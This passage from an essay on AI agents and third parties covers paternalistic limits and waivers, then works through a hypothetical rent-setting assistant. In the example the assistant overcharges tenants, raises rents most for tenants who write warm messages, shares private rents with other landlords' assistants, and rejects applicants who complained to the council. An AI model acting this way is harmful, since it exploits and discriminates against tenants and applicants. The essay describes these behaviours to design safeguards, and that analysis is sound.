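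This gives Ben a minimum that doesn't depend on Ana's feelings, without requiring her assistant to treat him as a second principal. But he must have had some say in the standards. If sellers write the rules for sellers' agents, the rules may permit the sale at $14,999. Standards based on what people consider normal can also drift, as when the buyers got used to high prices and came to see them as fair.

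### When a limit is paternalistic

Every limit overrules somebody, but not every limit is paternalistic. A rule that stops the assistant from emptying Ben's account overrules Ana for Ben's sake. A rule that stops it from selling the car to a man too ill to drive safely partly protects other people on the road, and to that extent isn't paternalistic either. But if the only reason for the rule is that the man would be better off without a car, the developer is being paternalistic toward him, as Ana might have been.

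A good way to tell them apart is to ask whether the person the limit protects could waive it. Ben may like the music at the garden parties. If he knows the facts and agrees to the parties, a rule that still forbids them for his sake replaces his judgment with the developer's. But if waivers are allowed, a persuasive assistant could talk him into one. A delay before the waiver takes effect would help, as would advice from an assistant that works for him.

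The experiments in which patient people imposed patience on others suggest that developers will tend to write their own ideals into their rules. The new Model Spec addresses this danger for users. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, it warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", and tells the model to point out what the user may have missed and then let them choose. The same approach would suit a bystander. The assistant can tell the buyer that the car is tiring on long drives, then let him decide.

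### A worked assessment

Suppose Ruth owns a building of ten flats and lets an assistant set the rents, order repairs and answer messages. She told it to get a good return. She has 300,000 a year to spend, and a typical tenant, Omar, has 30,000 a year left after rent.

The assistant has raised Omar's rent by 1. Ruth would have raised it by 0.2 herself, judging by similar buildings without assistants. Repairs now happen sooner, which is worth 0.3 to him, so he is 0.5 worse off than he would be without the assistant. His pay went up by 2 in the same year, so a comparison with the year before would have missed this loss. The assessor's first limit caps the rent at the level in similar buildings plus what the assistant's better service is worth to the tenant.

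Ruth gives her tenants nothing, so if the logarithm is roughly right, her α for Omar is at most 30/300, or 0.1. But when the assessor shows her what the increase did to him, she cancels it. Her α seems to be close to that limit, or else she dislikes taking money from him. The assistant had been acting as if she were indifferent, because nobody had shown her the effects. Before it makes any decision that would lower a tenant's utility by more than 0.2, it should now have to show her the tenant's loss beside her gain.

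It has also booked building work that would earn her 5 but cause the tenants a total loss of 8 from noise and dust. At an α of 0.1, she counts a small loss to a tenant about the same as a small loss to herself, so she would refuse the work if she were paying attention. Giving the tenants a right to compensation would stop the work even if she weren't paying attention.

The next test is whether Ruth respects what the tenants want. She thinks Omar should save more, so she offers him a rebate of 1, payable only into a locked savings account. She knows he would rather have cash, but he can turn the offer down, so the assessor allows it. But the assistant has also drafted a new lease that makes every tenant pay into such an account. That lease needs a limit requiring that tenants be able to rent the same flat at the same price without paying into the account.

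Omar is fond of Ruth and tells the assessor that he doesn't mind the higher rent. The assessor still records his loss in private utility, then checks how the assistant treats other friendly tenants. She finds that it has raised rents most for people who write warm messages, since they rarely argue. She forbids the assistant from using the tone of anyone's messages to set rents.

Omar notices a leak above the empty attic that could cost Ruth 10. The rotten kid theorem gives him no reason to report it, because Ruth makes no gifts that would shrink if she lost the money. A small payment for useful reports would give him a reason, but a restriction on the assistant would not.

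Ruth also lets the assistant excuse the rent of anyone whose bank balance is below 1 at the end of the month. Several tenants' balances fall the day before the check and recover the day after. Some of them may be paying other bills, so the assessor doesn't accuse anybody. The assistant replaces the test with a rule that it announces in advance. Each tenant may postpone two payments a year without giving a reason, and Ruth can allow more in cases of illness. The assistant no longer needs to see anyone's bank account.

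Other landlords on the street have assistants too, and these have begun to share what each tenant pays. Each assistant serves its own principal well, and the better they cooperate, the higher rents go. Competition law is the right remedy here. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, which makes rent-setting software, over a similar use of landlords' private data. The assessor bars the assistant from sharing rents that aren't public.

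The last group is the people who applied for a flat and didn't get one. The assistant has been turning away anyone who once complained to the council about repairs. Ruth has never heard of these applicants, so showing her the effects on tenants doesn't help them, and they have no lease to enforce. They need a rule against rejecting people for using their legal rights, and Ruth must not be able to switch it off. They also need to be told that an AI made the decision and which person can reverse it.
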